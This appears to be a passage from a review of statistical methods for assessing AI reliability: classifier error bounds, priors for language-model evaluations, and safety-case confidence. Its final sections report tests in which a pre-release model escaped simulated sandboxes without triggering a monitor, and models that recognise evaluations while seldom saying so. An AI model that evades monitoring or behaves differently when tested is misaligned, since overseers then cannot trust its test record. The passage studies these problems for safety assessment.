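The calculation needs six assumptions. The data must have the same distribution as real use, the separation between classes must hold beyond the data, and each cell must have a single right answer. Inputs must be spread evenly within a cell, the estimates for different cells must be independent, and the network must do better than random guessing in every cell. When a cell contains no data, Zhao and colleagues rely on the last assumption to take the network's majority answer as the right one. If the network is wrong about most of an empty cell, the method counts those mistakes as correct answers.

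| Data | Cells evaluated | Error on the test set | Estimated chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 0.080 | 0.0083 |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.018 | 0.0049 |
| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 23,000 | 0.085 | 0.23 |

If the test data follow the distribution of real use, the test error and the cell method estimate the same probability. Yet the two estimates differ almost tenfold for the sparse points and by a factor of 1.5 for the dense ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the cell method's lower estimates to the networks being robust on these simple problems. But majority voting could produce the same pattern by hiding mistakes in empty cells, since sparse data leave more cells empty. Until someone rules this out, an assessor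 should not prefer the lower figure.

The stated uncertainty is also implausibly small. For the Siemens case, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, only 0.2% above the estimate. The calculation treats the 62,500 cells as independent, so their errors largely cancel. But a map that understates the traffic near the border is wrong in the same direction about many cells, and those errors don't cancel. The bound also matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the formula gives a bound of about 0.009.

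Images have far too many possible cells to examine them all. Zhao and colleagues compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, but splitting each number's range into ten parts would still give 10^16 cells. They evaluated the 23,000 most likely cells, which took nearly seven seconds each, and gave no upper bound for either set of images.

Zhao and colleagues offer this work as a source of the prior knowledge that their CBI calculation for vehicles takes as given, and it is not itself CBI. That calculation starts from a belief that a car causes less than one death in nine billion miles. A misclassification rate of 0.0049 on a toy problem falls far short of supporting that belief, and an assessor would also have to work out how often a misclassification leads to a death. Salako and Muhammad's work on safety monitors comes closer to applying CBI directly to a classifier, since a monitor sorts planned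 manoeuvres into safe and dangerous ones.

### Default priors for comparing language models

Developers usually evaluate a language model on a fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right. Many add error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are often too narrow for small sets of questions. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, while a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%.

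Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, while Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95%. They chose this prior so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars, and because they consider more informative priors hard to justify. The test favoured their method, since they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones.

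The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a hierarchical Bayesian framework called HiBayES in 2025. It groups questions and lets results from one group inform the estimates for others, a technique called partial pooling. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HiBayES's priors as non-informative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also used hierarchical models, with weakly informative priors, to compare novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet.

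Such priors are usually adequate for comparisons. Suppose model A answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 80. The probability that A is really the better model is about 94% under both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior. Both models have enough successes and failures to outweigh either prior, and any remaining influence affects them similarly. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a related prior to rank models and reports a difference only when their intervals do not overlap.

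Claims about rare harm depend on the shape of the prior near a failure rate of zero, which these comparisons hardly test. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 dangerous requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under the uniform prior is 0.3%. At a million such requests a day, that allows almost 3,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about three million tests without a harmful answer, or about a third fewer under the Jeffreys prior. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations give no assurance about failure rates this low, because they draw the rates from a uniform distribution, and only one draw in a thousand is below one failure per 1,000 questions.

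Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous category. Suppose testers try a new kind of request ten times without a failure. Without pooling, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 8%. If results from other categories suggest a prior worth half a failure in 500 tests, the rate falls to 0.1%. That estimate is sensible if the new kind of request resembles the others, but ten tests are too few to tell whether it does.

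Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt two ideas from software reliability. They weight each type of task by how often users bring it to the model, and they use a set of priors so that the answer is a range. They also predict the chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure, whereas most evaluations report only an average score. Their model assumes that every task starts with no memory of earlier ones. They acknowledge that agents, which carry out long tasks in many dependent steps, violate this assumption and need a different kind of model.

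### Putting numbers on safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain them until the system is retired. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are considering using them too.

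Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in part of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. They first multiplied the confidence in each component, which assumes independence. They also added up the doubts, which gives a safe lower limit on overall confidence even if the doubts are related. With either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% in every component. At 90% each, the product falls to 48%. An argument with 50 components would need 99.9% in each for the same 95%.

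Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to justify 99.3%, especially for judgements about the future. They note that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim could need less.

They obtained probabilities for individual components by running a version of the Delphi method in which language models played all the experts. They value it mainly because others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. Repeatability helps reviewers, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake every time. Nobody can yet check the panel's estimates against a long record of frontier safety cases that turned out right or wrong. DO-178C defines how much assurance is enough for aircraft software, but standards for frontier models do not yet do this.

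The resulting number is a measure of confidence in an argument, not a posterior probability calculated from a test record. Barrett and colleagues mention that a developer could instead put a probability inside the claim, for example that harm above a stated size has at most a given chance of occurring. An assessor could try to support such a claim with CBI, but would need a likelihood that describes how the model's failures arise.

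### Obstacles that stated beliefs can reduce

Developers update language models often. An assessor can carry evidence over from the old version to the new one, as with a self-driving car, if they can justify a probability that the new version is no worse.

Assessors can also partly manage uncertainty about how people will use a model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in a million ordinary requests and to one in 1,000 requests about a sensitive subject. If that subject makes up 0.1% of requests, the overall rate is about two in a million. If its share rises to 1%, the rate is about 11 in a million. An assessor who can defend a range for the share can report the highest overall rate within it. This approach fails when users find an entirely new purpose for the model, because no earlier test covers it.

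A model's answers to questions about the same passage, or to rewordings of one request, tend to succeed or fail together, so an assessor who counts them as independent trials overstates the evidence. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for questions in clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size they tried. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) forms the clusters from numerical representations of the prompts. These methods use a likelihood that allows for dependence, and the assessor uses the prior to express beliefs about how strongly the answers are related. As with reactor tests, a small remaining doubt about dependence can still limit how much reliability an assessor can claim from a record without failures.

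### Obstacles that undermine the likelihood

Operational testing assumes that how often an input occurs does not depend on whether it triggers a fault. A user looking for failures breaks this assumption. If each new attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker will learn from the failed attempts. Other people can then copy a prompt that works, which makes that input more common. A more careful prior on the average failure rate cannot correct for this. An assessor could measure failures per hour of attack by skilled testers, but would then need reason to think that future attackers will be no better.

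The likelihood also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate is twice as high as a clean log suggests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could often escape unnoticed from the weakest of several simulated sandboxes. Of the escape attempts it carried out, 45% succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had asked the model to escape, with its safeguards switched off and a monitor that saw only its actions. The model refused in 64% of all runs, and the 45% excludes those refusals. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use, but it shows that a clean log is weaker evidence than it used to be.

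A model that recognises tests creates a more basic problem, because it may fail at one rate in tests and at another in use. The test record then provides a likelihood only for the failure rate in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in all those cases. The tests could still be representative if it considered this possibility just as often during real work.

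Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

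A small calculation shows why more tests of the same kind do not help. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a model behaves the same in tests and in use. If it does, the assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.0001 and 10% to a rate of 0.01. The assessor gives the other 5% to a model that never fails in tests but fails on 1% of real tasks. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability of such a model rises to 6.1%, because it was certain to pass. The expected failure rate in use is then 0.0007, seven times what it would be without the 5% doubt.

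The assessor can include this doubt in a prior, but no number of clean tests will reduce it. Reducing it takes evidence that would differ between the two possibilities, such as a checked sample of the model's real work, or an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested and measures how its behavior changes.
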